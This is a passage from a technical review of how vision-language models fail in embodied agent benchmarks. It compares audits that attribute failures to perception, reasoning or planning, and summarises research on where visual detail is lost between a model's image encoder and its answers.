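|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80 | 150 | 175 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 80 | 170 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 130 | 65 | 185 | 105 |

Correct lists helped all three models, but only Claude benefited from its own lists. On a separate set of difficult Atari frames, Claude's lists had an F1 score of 0.715, compared with 0.189 for Gemini and 0.124 for GPT-4o. Baghel and Chopra conclude that lists help only when the model can extract them reliably. These scores come from two runs each, and some results don't fit this conclusion. Gemini still scored better in Pong and Breakout with its own poor lists, and in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4o did as well with its own list as with a correct one.

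Results without an image were poor, even though a list of stacks was all the planner needed in BW-PO. The difference may be that a classical planner can use such a list exactly, while an LLM has to work out from coordinates where a ball is heading. In Breakout, the models were prompted to use the objects' velocities, but the example that Baghel and Chopra print contains none.

They also found that Claude's F1 score rose from 0.31 to 0.68 when they enlarged the frames from 160 by 210 pixels to 1280 by 720. Enlarging a picture adds no information, so the original frames already contained the objects Claude had missed.

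## Audits of failed episodes in embodied benchmarks

Giving an agent a correct list of objects shows how many failures better perception would prevent, but not why any particular episode failed. Researchers find that out through audits, in which a person, an AI model or a program reviews the record of each failed episode and assigns it a cause.

Most audits sort failures by some version of four causes. Suppose an agent fails to put a cellphone on an armchair. The cause is perception if the phone was in view and the agent didn't notice it, reasoning if the agent noticed the phone but wrongly concluded that the job was already done, planning if it went to the armchair without first picking up the phone, and execution if it reached for the phone and knocked it to the floor. Many simulators carry out every valid command perfectly, so audits of agents in those simulators find little or no execution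 error.

Audits take few resources because they need only the episode logs. But an episode often contains several mistakes, and the auditor has to decide which one caused the failure. The share of failures that published audits attribute to perception ranges from 4% to 73%.

### Early audits of GPT-4o

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind EMMA, tested 19 models in *EMBODIEDBENCH* on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. Two environments accept broad commands such as "find an apple", and two require small movements of a robot or its arm. At each planning step, the model describes the current image in words, reflects on its past actions, reasons about the goal, and writes a plan that software can run. The error categories follow these stages.

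The audit covered 110 failures by GPT-4o, ten from each subset of tasks. Sixty came from EB-ALFRED, the household environment, and 50 from EB-Manipulation, where the model controls a robot arm.

| Cause | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 55% | 44% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 23% |
| Perception | 4% | 33% |

The most common household errors were leaving out a step (23%) and choosing an invalid action (22%). In another 13%, the model stopped early because it treated the task as finished.

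Perception's 4% amounts to two or three episodes, and a sample of 60 could produce that even if the true share were 10%. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o hardly needed images in EB-ALFRED, where it succeeded 56.3% of the time with them and 58.0% without. The simulator supplies between 171 and 298 possible commands, which name the objects, and a command such as "find an apple" takes the agent to the apple. The agent also gets text feedback when an action fails. The agent can't fail by overlooking an apple if the simulator finds it, so the low share reflects the design of the test more than the quality of GPT-4o's vision.

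Images mattered much more in the navigation and robot-arm tasks. Without them, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.7% to 17.4% in navigation and from 28.9% to 16.2% in the arm tasks. The arm tasks came with estimates of the objects' positions and boxes drawn around the objects, but perception errors still accounted for a third of the failures. On the basic arm tasks, removing the boxes lowered success from 39.6% to 27.1%.

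These scores are old. The best result on EB-ALFRED in early 2025 was 64.0%, and RoboAgent has since reached 67.0%. The audit covers the failures of a model released in 2024, and newer models may fail for different reasons.

Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDEVAL*, gave their agents less help. The models received images, the task and a list of options, with no description of the scene. GPT-4o completed 25.0% of the 328 tasks, while people who had never seen the tasks completed 97.3%. The paper groups the errors into four types without saying how common each one was:

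- hallucination in grounding, which covers both inventing objects and overlooking real ones such as laptops or keys
- insufficient exploration, such as answering a question before looking around
- poor spatial reasoning, such as misreading "to my left"
- wrong planning, such as circling aimlessly or picking up the same object again and again

Putting invented and overlooked objects in one category hides the fact that they need different remedies. An agent that overlooks a set of keys needs a better description or a direct question, while one that invents them needs a reason to doubt what it reports. The separate category for exploration is more useful because it distinguishes agents that never turned towards the keys from those that had them in view and overlooked them.

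### Perceptual errors behind faulty reasoning

*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits embodied tasks into their component skills. Rinsing a cup, for example, involves knowing which step comes next, locating the tap, finding a path to it, pointing to its handle and predicting how the handle will move. The benchmark's 4,469 items test 14 such skills with questions about images and videos, and include 35 household episodes broken into a series of questions. Because the questions are separate, an early mistake can't send the agent to the wrong room and ruin the later steps.

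GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models tested, at 52%, compared with 89% for people. Qi and colleagues then classified GPT-4o's errors across all 14 skills. They labelled 54.8% as perceptual errors, 22.4% as reasoning errors, and the rest as a mixture of the two.

The choice of questions accounts for some of this. Six of the 14 skills require the model to point at something or draw a box around it, and most mistakes on such questions will be about finding the right spot. Perceptual errors also outnumbered reasoning errors on the questions meant to test spatial reasoning and planning, which is better evidence. In one example, the model mistook a poster for a journal and so got a spatial relation involving the journal wrong. Anyone who checked only the final answer would have counted this as a failure of spatial reasoning.

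Asking the models to reason step by step mostly made little difference and sometimes lowered their scores. This makes sense if the model has picked out the wrong object, because more reasoning about the poster won't help it find the journal.

The perceptual label is broad, however. In the planning questions, the most common error was misunderstanding an action in a video. In one of the paper's examples, a smaller model, InternVL3-8B, attended to the part of the image where someone was stirring but failed to recognise the action. A different auditor might call this a failure of interpretation, since the model had apparently attended to the right region. Qi and colleagues also found that models often left out earlier steps or context in planning questions, a weakness closer to memory. Their remedy, BEAR-Agent, supplies tools for both problems.

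### Seeing the couch and still failing to sit on it

Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCLAW*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their agents control a simulated human body. Every half second, a VLM receives a first-person image, the goal and a written history, and chooses one simple movement, such as walking a certain distance, turning by a certain angle or sitting at a certain height. A separate program turns the choice into realistic motion. Walls and furniture can block the body, but it can't lose its balance, so most failures come from the VLM's choices.

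The agent has to find an object of a given type and stop within 20 centimetres of it. If the target is a bed, couch or toilet, the agent must also sit on it. Of the 1,218 episodes, set in 41 houses, 597 require sitting. The best of the nine VLMs, Gemini-3.1, found the target in 64.9% of all episodes and reached it in 42.4%. It sat on the target in 16.8% of the episodes that required sitting.

A program with fixed rules assigned one cause to every failure by all nine models.

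| Stage | Failures | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 5,489 of 10,962 | Poor exploration 38%, visible target never acknowledged 23%, moving without progress 12%, coming close without looking at it 10%, stuck 9%, starting too far away 6%, turning back 3% |
| Reaching it | 3,706 of 5,473 | Stopping too far away 30%, not noticing arrival 20%, losing sight of it 16%, stuck 14%, moving without progress 10%, claiming to see it when it is out of view 9% |
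| Sitting on it | 513 of 726 | Sitting on nothing 58%, never sitting 19%, sitting on the wrong thing 14%, leaving the seat 9% |

The program counts a target as overlooked if it covered at least 100 pixels of the 512-by-512 image at some point but the model never reported it. The target became visible to Gemini-3.1 in 69.9% of episodes, and the model failed to acknowledge it in about one in 14 of those. GPT-5.5 failed to acknowledge about one visible target in eight.

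The 23% may even overstate the role of perception. The program checks for an unacknowledged target first, so an episode gets this label even if the agent also spent half its time stuck behind a table. And 100 pixels is only a 10-by-10 patch, which a person might also miss.

Claude-4.8 did worse. It had the target in view in 55.7% of episodes but acknowledged it in only 32.6%, so it missed 41% of visible targets. Siyao and colleagues' description of recognition as "largely solved" holds only for the stronger models in their test.

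Two features of the test also make the VLM less likely to overlook the target than in the phone example. First, the VLM knows the goal, and its prompt requires it to state at every step whether the target is visible, whereas PRISM's planner had to come up with that question itself. Second, the targets are chairs, beds, couches, potted plants, toilets and televisions, and in the StopWatch tests, recognition was most reliable for large furniture. The results therefore show that most current VLMs will usually report a large object if asked about it directly. This is consistent with the ALFWorld evidence, where a VLM left objects out of its descriptions but found 93% of them when asked.

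"Poor exploration," the largest category at the finding stage, covers episodes in which the target never came into view and no other rule applied. The agent has at most 100 steps, or about 50 seconds of movement, so a sensible search that ran out of time would get the same label as an aimless one.

Siyao and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to a lack of "embodied self-awareness", meaning that the model loses track of where its body is and what it has just done. GPT-5.5 came within 20 centimetres of the target in 27.7% of episodes but stopped there in only 13.9%, so it failed to recognise half of its arrivals. Many agents that reached a seat lowered themselves onto empty space. The agents had no sense of touch and no direct information about the position of their limbs, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the models may have lacked an input that a person would have.

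One experiment suggests that some of these failures do come from poor use of the image. In a checking step before certain actions, the model answers narrow questions about the current view, such as whether the path ahead is clear or whether the body has reached the target. On 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B, removing this step cut the share of targets reached from 27% to 2%, while the share found fell only from 58% to 51%. Episodes also shortened from 78.5 steps to 47.5, which suggests that the agents were stopping too soon. The current image often seems to have contained enough evidence that the couch was still some way off, but that evidence affected the model's choice only after the model was asked a specific question about the image.

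### Errors as actions become finer

Sitting down requires more precise movement than walking towards a couch. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how precision affects models' errors. Its questions, based on recordings of real robots, describe actions at three levels. The top level gives the action's purpose, such as "close the fridge". The middle level describes the motion, such as moving along one axis while rotating around another. The bottom level gives seven numbers for the change in the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper. Some questions show the images before and after an action and ask what the action was. Others give the first image and the action and ask which image comes next.

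The best of 34 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, got 58.4% right, compared with 95.6% for people. Perception accounted for 59% of its sampled errors at the top level, 51% in the middle and 44% at the bottom. The rest were reasoning errors, including errors in reasoning about space and motion.

The trend is plausible but not very secure. The paper gives the sample as 150 errors, or 50 per level, but 59% and 51% can't be shares of 50 cases. Another sentence can be read as meaning 100 errors per level, which would fit. The drop from 59% to 44% would be a little more than twice its standard error with 100 errors per level, but only one and a half times with 50.

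The perceptual share of errors can also fall without the model's perception improving. Gemini-2.5-Pro got about 30% of the questions wrong at the top level, 57% in the middle and 39% at the bottom. Multiplying these rates by the shares of each error type gives perceptual errors on roughly 17%, 29% and 17% of all questions, and reasoning errors on roughly 12%, 28% and 22%. So the model made about as many perceptual errors with numerical movements as with named goals, but nearly twice as many reasoning errors.

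The audit also separates perceptual errors into "positive" hallucinations, where the model invents something, and "negative" ones, where it overlooks something. Negative hallucinations, the closer match to omissions, made up 31% of all errors at the top level and 21% at the bottom. Positive ones were about as common at every level, which is a reason to be wary of any remedy that simply makes a model report more.

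### Where frontier models stand

None of these audits covers the strongest models of late 2026. Two recent benchmarks do, although neither involves an agent with a body.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

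Claude Fable 5.2, one of the AI models being tested, assigned these causes, but a second judge from another company chose the same cause 84% of the time and found almost the same share for perception. More importantly, 58% of the questions include an image, so perception would account for a large share of failures even if images were no harder than text. The total also mostly reflects weaker models, since the two lowest-scoring models produced nearly a third of all failures and the top five together produced about 9%.

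Extra reasoning did little to help Gemini 4 Carbon on vision tasks. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model correctly answered every question in a group of four close variants on all four tries. When they lowered the model's reasoning effort from high to low, this score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks. A model can use reasoning to work out an answer from facts it already has, but reasoning apparently adds few new facts about the picture, even though the model still has the picture as input. Human volunteers showed the reverse pattern of difficulty. They were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics on the questions that Kelly and colleagues first considered.

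The models did much worse on *HUMANITY'S SIXTH SENSE* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tests what people infer from a scene at a glance. One question is whether a car will fit between two parked ones, and another is why a person has stopped running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra got 53.6% of the 522 tasks right, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the images and videos, it scored 6.6%, so it could rarely guess the answers.

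Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 failures by 25 models. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, 41% to errors in inferring something the picture doesn't show, and 5% to faulty logic. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which is the closest equivalent here to leaving out the phone. The designers had rejected any question that a close-up of the relevant area would immediately answer, so the models were missing cues whose importance depended on the rest of the scene, as the phone's importance depends on the goal.

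When at least five models failed the same task, a median of 80% of their failures had the same cause. If different models tend to miss the same cue, having a second model check the first will help less than it would if their errors were independent.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree less than they seem to once we separate agents that act from models that answer questions.

| Audit | Models | What the model received | Share blamed on perception |
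|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, household | GPT-4o | Images, named commands, feedback | 4% |
| Yang and colleagues, robot arm | GPT-4o | Images with boxes, object positions | 33% |
| Siyao and colleagues, finding | Nine VLMs | Images, written history | 23% |
| Siyao and colleagues, reaching | Nine VLMs | Images, written history | 9% |
| Bao and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Images, possible answers | 44% to 59% |
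| Guo and colleagues | 25 models | Image or video, question | 53% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Images or video, question | 54.8% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 18 models | Question, often with an image | 73% |

In the first four rows, where an agent has to act, perception is blamed for at most a third of failures. In the last four, where a model answers questions, it is blamed for roughly half or more. A model that answers a question about a picture can't search the wrong room, get stuck behind a table or stop too early, so perception accounts for a larger share of its failures. A high share in a question-answering test therefore doesn't show that perception would be the main obstacle for an agent in a home.

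Audits also disagree because they treat episodes with more than one mistake differently. Suppose an agent overlooks something important in 30% of episodes and, independently, makes a fatal planning error in 50%. It will then fail in 65 episodes out of 100: 15 with only a perceptual error, 35 with only a planning error and 15 with both. If perception comes first, an auditor who blames the earliest error will attribute 30 of the 65 failures (46%) to perception. An auditor who blames planning whenever the plan was bad will attribute 15 (23%) to perception. Perfect perception would rescue only the 15 episodes with no planning error, so blaming the earliest error would make the benefit look twice as large as it is. Tests with oracle perception avoid this problem because they measure the rescued episodes directly.

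The rules in HumanCLAW show how much the order of the tests can matter. At the finding stage, the program tests for a perceptual error first, but at the reaching stage, the test for wrongly claiming to see the target comes sixth out of seven. If an agent mistakes an armchair across the room for the couch, walks up to it and stops, the program records that the agent stopped too far away, not that it made a perceptual error.

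Auditors also disagree about what counts as a perception error. Kelly and colleagues include misjudging a position, and Guo and colleagues include misjudging size and fit. When an agent stops because it thinks a distant couch is within reach, Siyao and colleagues classify the failure as a problem with spatial self-awareness. Counting those cases as perceptual would raise perception's share of failures at the reaching stage from 9% to 39%. The dispute is partly about words, but the label can affect which remedy researchers try, such as a better image encoder or a contact sensor.

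Auditors who start from a model's written description will probably undercount omissions. They can catch an invented CD by looking for it in the image, but a description that leaves out a phone gives them no reason to look for one. The pixel counts in HumanCLAW avoid this problem because they record when the target was in view. But neither the descriptions nor the pixel counts can show whether Claude-4.8 failed to recognise the many targets it didn't report, or recognised them and left them out.

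Finally, the help a benchmark gives an agent can remove a cause of failure that an audit would otherwise find. EB-ALFRED gives the agent the names of objects and takes it to them, so most of the failures are in planning. A simple check is to run the agent without images before auditing it. GPT-4o did no worse in EB-ALFRED without images, so few of its failures there could have been perceptual. An audit of the household tasks in SCOPER would reveal more about what GPT-6 Astra sees, because it did far worse on them with black images.

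## Studies of where the detail is lost inside the model

When an audit doesn't show whether a VLM failed to recognise a couch or just didn't mention it, researchers can examine the vectors inside the model as it processes an image. They need access to those vectors, so most of this work covers models with public weights rather than the strongest commercial ones.

### From pixels to words

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, describe how several common VLMs turn an image into words. Software first resizes the image to a fixed size and cuts it into a grid of square patches. LLaVA-1.5, for example, cuts a 336 by 336 pixel image into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder produces one vector for each patch, and the connector turns these vectors into image tokens, which the LLM receives before the words of the prompt.

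A phone takes up very little of this grid. At a distance of 2 metres, a camera with a square frame and a 60-degree field of view captures an area about 2.3 metres across. A phone 15 cm long and 7 cm wide, facing the camera at that distance, measures about 22 by 10 pixels after resizing. That is 0.2% of the image, or slightly more than the area of one of the 576 patches. Because the phone rarely lines up with the grid, it touches four or five patches on average, and each of their vectors also represents part of the chair. If the phone lies flat on the seat, the camera views it at an angle and its area in the image may shrink by half.

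Some models compress the image further. Qwen2.5-VL's connector pools each two-by-two block of patches into one token, according to *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a study of how VLMs judge surface slant. At the same image size, the phone would cover less than a third of the area that one token represents. The connectors in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP produce a fixed number of tokens, no matter how cluttered the room is.

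A bigger input image would help. Doubling its width and height gives the phone four times as many patches, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that it also increases the attention computation sixteenfold. An agent can get the same enlargement with no extra computation by walking from 2 metres to 1 metre away from the phone.

Most VLMs extract features from the image separately and combine them with the text afterwards, according to a researcher quoted in TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024). In such a model, a prompt that mentions a phone can't change the encoder's vectors. The VLM in PRISM answered the planner's questions with an F1 score of 0.92, so its encoder must already have preserved most of the objects the planner asked about.

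Inside the LLM, information moves from the image tokens to the text tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that the vectors for the words of a prompt such as "describe the image" store global information about the picture. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well the image vectors could separate objects from their surroundings. Their ability to do so improved over the first two-thirds of the LLM's layers and then dropped steeply. The drop may do no harm if the earlier layers have already passed what the answer needs to the text tokens, but it leaves little chance to recover a detail they did not pass on.

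Even when a detail reaches this stage, the model can still output a more probable word instead. In one picture from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. Su and colleagues describe this as replacing what is there with what the context leads one to expect, but caution that such examples don't establish the mechanism.

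### Details the encoder does not preserve

Many open VLMs use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained on images and captions to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested whether CLIP also gives overly similar vectors to images that look different. It searched two large image collections for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. People then wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

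The resulting test has 150 pairs of images, and a model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair. Random guessing would earn 25% of the points, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A score far below 25% suggests that a model often gives the same answer for both images. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

The study also tested ten CLIP-type encoders without an LLM, by having them match images to short descriptions. Their average scores ranged from 19.3% to 39.3%. Larger encoders and more training data helped with colour and the state of objects, but not with seven other kinds of detail, including direction, number and viewpoint. On the presence of specific features, the category closest to noticing a phone, no encoder got more than 4 of the 15 pairs right.

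These results show that encoder blindness exists, but not how common it is in a home, because the researchers chose image pairs that confuse CLIP. They also chose the pairs using one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA's LLM receives hundreds of patch vectors per image, which may preserve more detail.

Showing that the encoder causes the full model's errors is harder. The study reports correlations above 0.7 between CLIP's scores and those of two VLMs across the nine kinds of detail, but with only nine data points, a correlation of that size is barely statistically significant. Adding DINOv2's vectors raised LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7%, still worse than guessing. With the newer LLaVA-1.5, the same change raised the score from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs.

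A planning task provides another test of the encoder. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning*, Aghzal, Yue and colleagues (2024) showed VLMs two routes through the same maze and asked which one suited a given purpose. For instance, a large truck needs a route with few sharp turns, while a vehicle hiding from an enemy should stay close to the walls. When the routes were shown as flat drawings, GPT-4o chose correctly 66.5% of the time, and the other eight models scored between 48% and 52%, close to chance.

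The models did much better when the prompt also included measurements of each route, such as its length and its distance from the walls. GPT-4o's score rose to 86.0%, and Qwen2-VL's rose from 50.2% to 73.1%. With the measurements and no image, GPT-4o scored 89.4%. It could therefore work out what the purpose required, and lost most of its points when extracting the measurements from the image. Without the measurements, it correctly compared the routes' number of sharp turns 76% of the time, but their average distance from the walls only 53% of the time.

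Aghzal and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT on 13,500 pairs of routes, but it still chose correctly only 52% of the time. Fine-tuning the vision encoder as well gave 51%. When the training included written measurements of the routes, the model reached 96%, so the decision itself was easy to learn.

Aghzal and colleagues then used a probe to test whether the fault was in the encoder. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information can be read from them. This one took the vectors of two route images and classified the images as the same or different. It scored 50% to 54% with six encoders, and 72% to 78% after the researchers trained the encoders further on this task. They conclude that the original encoders can't distinguish the routes and need training for the specific task.

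The probe is weaker evidence than it seems. A linear classifier scores each image's vector separately and adds the scores, so it has no general way to check whether the vectors match. Comparing the vectors directly would have separated most pairs, because identical images always have a similarity of exactly 1, while different routes had average similarities of 0.76 to 0.91. The study provides stronger evidence that the full models couldn't extract the measurements and that general fine-tuning didn't teach them to.

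### Details the language model does not use

If the encoder were the main problem, a VLM would do about as well as its encoder allows. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hidden in plain sight* by comparing VLMs with their own encoders. In one task, an image has a dot on part of an object, and a second image has four lettered dots. The VLM has to name the letter of the matching dot. To test the encoder alone, a program compares the encoder's vector at the first dot with its vectors at the four lettered dots and picks the most similar one. Fu and colleagues also gave the VLM a blank image to find out how often it would be right without the picture.

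These are their results for a VLM that uses CLIP:

| Task | Encoder alone | Full VLM | VLM with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match the same point in two photographs | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match parts with the same use | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
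| Find the image with a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

The encoder alone did better on every task. Giving the VLM the real picture raised its score by about two points at most, except on art style. Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in three widely used VLMs whose encoders had been adapted to work with their LLMs. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a related failure with optical illusions, where many models kept the same answer after a change to the image made that answer wrong.

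Fu and colleagues then tested whether the connector or the LLM destroys the information. The same comparisons of vectors still worked after the connector and through most of the LLM's layers, though for some tasks and encoders they failed in the final layer. To test whether the wording of the prompt was at fault, they added up to ten trainable vectors to it and tuned them on 1,000 examples, which barely helped. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the LLM on 5,000 examples, changing the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, training the LLM helped most. On the dot-matching tasks, it also increased attention to the dots and their letters.

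The comparison gives the encoder an advantage, because the program receives the positions of the dots and a rule for comparing them, while the VLM has to find the dots and work out what the question requires. For the distance task, Fu and colleagues also trained an extra component to estimate depth. The gap therefore reflects everything a VLM has to do to turn its vectors into an answer, including finding the right place in the image. The comparison is still relevant to the missing phone, because a planner's question also specifies what to look for.

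Other studies of open models also found that useful information goes unused. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, a probe on Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens predicted one measure of a surface's slant almost perfectly (R² = 0.988, where 1 is perfect), although the model itself judged slant poorly. Tests on three other VLMs also suggested that the problem lies in the step from vision to language. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the LLM's deeper layers to locate the relevant part of an image and then highlighted it, which made answers more accurate in four families of VLMs without any training. Large VLMs can also be worse than small encoders such as CLIP at classifying images, according to *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025).

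The LLM can also make up for a weak encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, blocked some of the attention in three VLMs that use CLIP, so that each patch's vector contained less information about the rest of the image. The LLM largely recovered the lost performance. Improving the encoder may therefore sometimes duplicate work the LLM can already do.

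Whether a detail has a name also matters. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that VLMs matched things across images much better when the things had familiar names, even though probes found enough information inside the models to match the unnamed ones too. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The lack of a name could explain why a model overlooks an oddly shaped part or the difference between two similar mugs, but not why it misses a phone, which has a familiar name.

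### Small objects

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of size by grouping questions about written text in photographs according to how much of the image the answer occupied. Small answers took up less than 0.5% of the image and large ones at least 5%. The phone from the earlier calculation, at 0.2%, would count as small. They then retested each model with both the original image and an enlarged crop around the answer.

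| Model | Small | Small, with crop | Large | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

Every model did worse when the answer was small in the image, and cropping helped most in those cases. Cropping also shows the model where the answer is and removes distractions, so magnification may not account for the whole gain. But cropping showed the model where the large answers were too, and LLaVA-1.5 gained only 6 points on those, compared with 31 on the small ones. Most of the extra benefit for small text therefore probably came from magnification.

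Zhang and colleagues next checked whether the models were attending to the wrong part of the image. They measured how heavily the LLM weights each image token when it starts its answer. For each part of the image, they divided the attention under a specific question by the attention under the prompt "Write a general description of the image." They compared the region containing the answer with other regions of the same size. In most layers, the question raised attention to the correct region more than to the others, and the effect was about equally strong whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

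So the models usually attended to the right region but often couldn't identify what was there. Because the measure divides by attention under a general prompt, it also shows that a specific question shifts attention towards the relevant region. A VLM asked only for a goal-blind description of the scene gets no such shift towards the phone.

Reading small letters takes more detail than noticing an object, so these results may overstate the problem for household objects. Zhang and colleagues also built a system that chose the crop automatically, which raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2% on the text questions but only from 85.3% to 87.3% on POPE, which asks whether objects are present. Still, recognition in the StopWatch tests described earlier was least reliable for small or thin objects, so size does seem to matter in homes too.

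More pixels don't always help. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, increasing LLaVA's input from 224 to 336 pixels a side raised its score only from 5.5% to 6.0%, perhaps because details such as which way a dog is facing are hard to encode at any size. *SemVink* (2025) tested VLMs on pictures with content hidden in their overall pattern, and the models could recognise it only after the pictures were shrunk. At full size, attention went mostly to the background detail. A robot that relied entirely on close-ups could have the same trouble with the layout of a room.

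### What captions teach a model to mention

A VLM may also omit the phone because people rarely mention phones when they describe a room. A model that learns to write captions adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(next word | image, earlier words)

Training on captions rewards the model for predicting the words that people wrote. If the caption for a photograph is "a living room with a chair and a table", mentioning the phone on the chair makes the model's prediction worse, even though the phone is there.

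A model can recognize an object and still never mention it, because of how it chooses its words. Suppose people mention the phone in 30% of their captions for rooms like this one. A perfectly trained model would also give such a mention a probability of about 30%. If the software always picks the most probable next word, as Zhang and colleagues' set-up does, the description will probably leave out the phone every time.

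Captions can affect the encoder too. CLIP is trained to match each image with its own caption, and an object that the caption doesn't mention contributes little to that match. Training therefore does little to make the encoder preserve small background objects.

*EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of a training bias. It tested 89 VLMs on images relevant to robots. When several objects fitted a description, the models tended to locate only the most prominent one. They counted almost as well as people when one object matched, but much worse when several or none did. Shan and colleagues blame training data, because widely used datasets for locating objects mostly assume one target per image. These datasets consist of references to particular objects, so the result supports the general idea of a training bias more than the specific claim about captions.

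Their results also suggest that the models had information about some of the objects they missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's counting score rose from 67.0 to 70.5 when it had to draw a box around each object as well as count them. Three of the other four models tested also improved, one of them only barely, and InternVL3.5 got worse.

None of these studies tested the caption explanation directly. A direct test would be to train two copies of a VLM on the same images, one with ordinary captions and the other with captions that also list small objects such as phones. If the second copy mentioned phones more often but answered questions about them no better, the captions would mainly be affecting what the model writes. If its answers improved too, the captions would also be affecting what it recognises.

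### What a probe can and cannot show

When a probe succeeds, the information is in the model's vectors in a form that a simple classifier can read, but the model may not use it when choosing an action. Researchers train a probe on one question, with the correct answers, so a probe for phones is trained to detect phones, while a VLM describing a room has to select which details to mention without being told that phones matter.

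A failed probe is even harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders, including those of ten VLMs it evaluated, such as recent versions of Qwen and Gemma. It retrained each probe 1,000 times with the correct answers shuffled to measure what a probe would score by chance. It warns that a score near chance doesn't prove the information is absent, because another method might recover it. Its main probes used the average of an encoder's vectors, which is a poor way to find small details. In the earlier example, the phone touches four or five of the 576 patches, so they make up less than 1% of the average.

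Probing a model at several points narrows down where it loses a detail. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs' answers with the results of probes on the encoder, the connector and the LLM's output. The same method could show whether the phone in a household scene was still detectable just before the model began its description.

A model's own explanation does not reliably show which visual details it used. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites findings that VLMs' explanations include the visual cues behind their answers even less often than the textual ones, and that they sometimes describe re-examining an image when no re-examination took place. An audit that relies on a model's written reasoning can therefore miss evidence that affected its choice, or record a check that never happened.

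To find out whether an agent uses a detail, researchers have to change the detail and see what happens. In a simulator, they could run the same step with and without the phone on the chair, keeping everything else fixed. If a probe can't tell the two images apart, the encoder may have lost the phone. If the probe can tell them apart but the descriptions are the same, the loss comes later in the VLM. If the descriptions differ but the action doesn't, the planner didn't use the detail.

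Where a detail is lost probably depends on the detail. A phone across the room may be too small for the image patches to capture, while the encoder can fail to capture which way a dog is facing even when the dog fills the frame. The distance between objects may be present in the vectors but have no effect on the model's answer. In EPIC-Bench, the best model scored 54.8 out of 100 overall but only 30.4 at locating the area needed for an action, such as the part of an object to hold.

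Current models are uneven in the same way. On HumanSightBench, which has 2,876 questions, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly at least once in three tries on 84.0% of the line-tracing questions, 56.5% of the relative-orientation questions and 27.5% of the counting questions. The designers had removed questions that were easy for the models, so these figures don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would fail in ordinary use. Su and colleagues add that errors could come from misunderstanding the question or from reasoning, as well as from perception.

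A single detail can also be lost at more than one stage. In a larger input image, the phone might cover enough patches for the encoder to preserve it, but a model trained on ordinary captions could still describe the scene as a chair, a table and some objects.

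## Trials of remedies and what they reveal about causes

A detail can be lost at several points between the camera and the action, so a remedy that acts at only one point also tests whether the detail is lost there. If an agent misses a phone on a chair but finds it once software enlarges the chair, the phone was already in the picture, and something about the full view kept the model from using it. If an agent does no better when given a correct list of everything in view, its failures probably don't come from missing what is in view.

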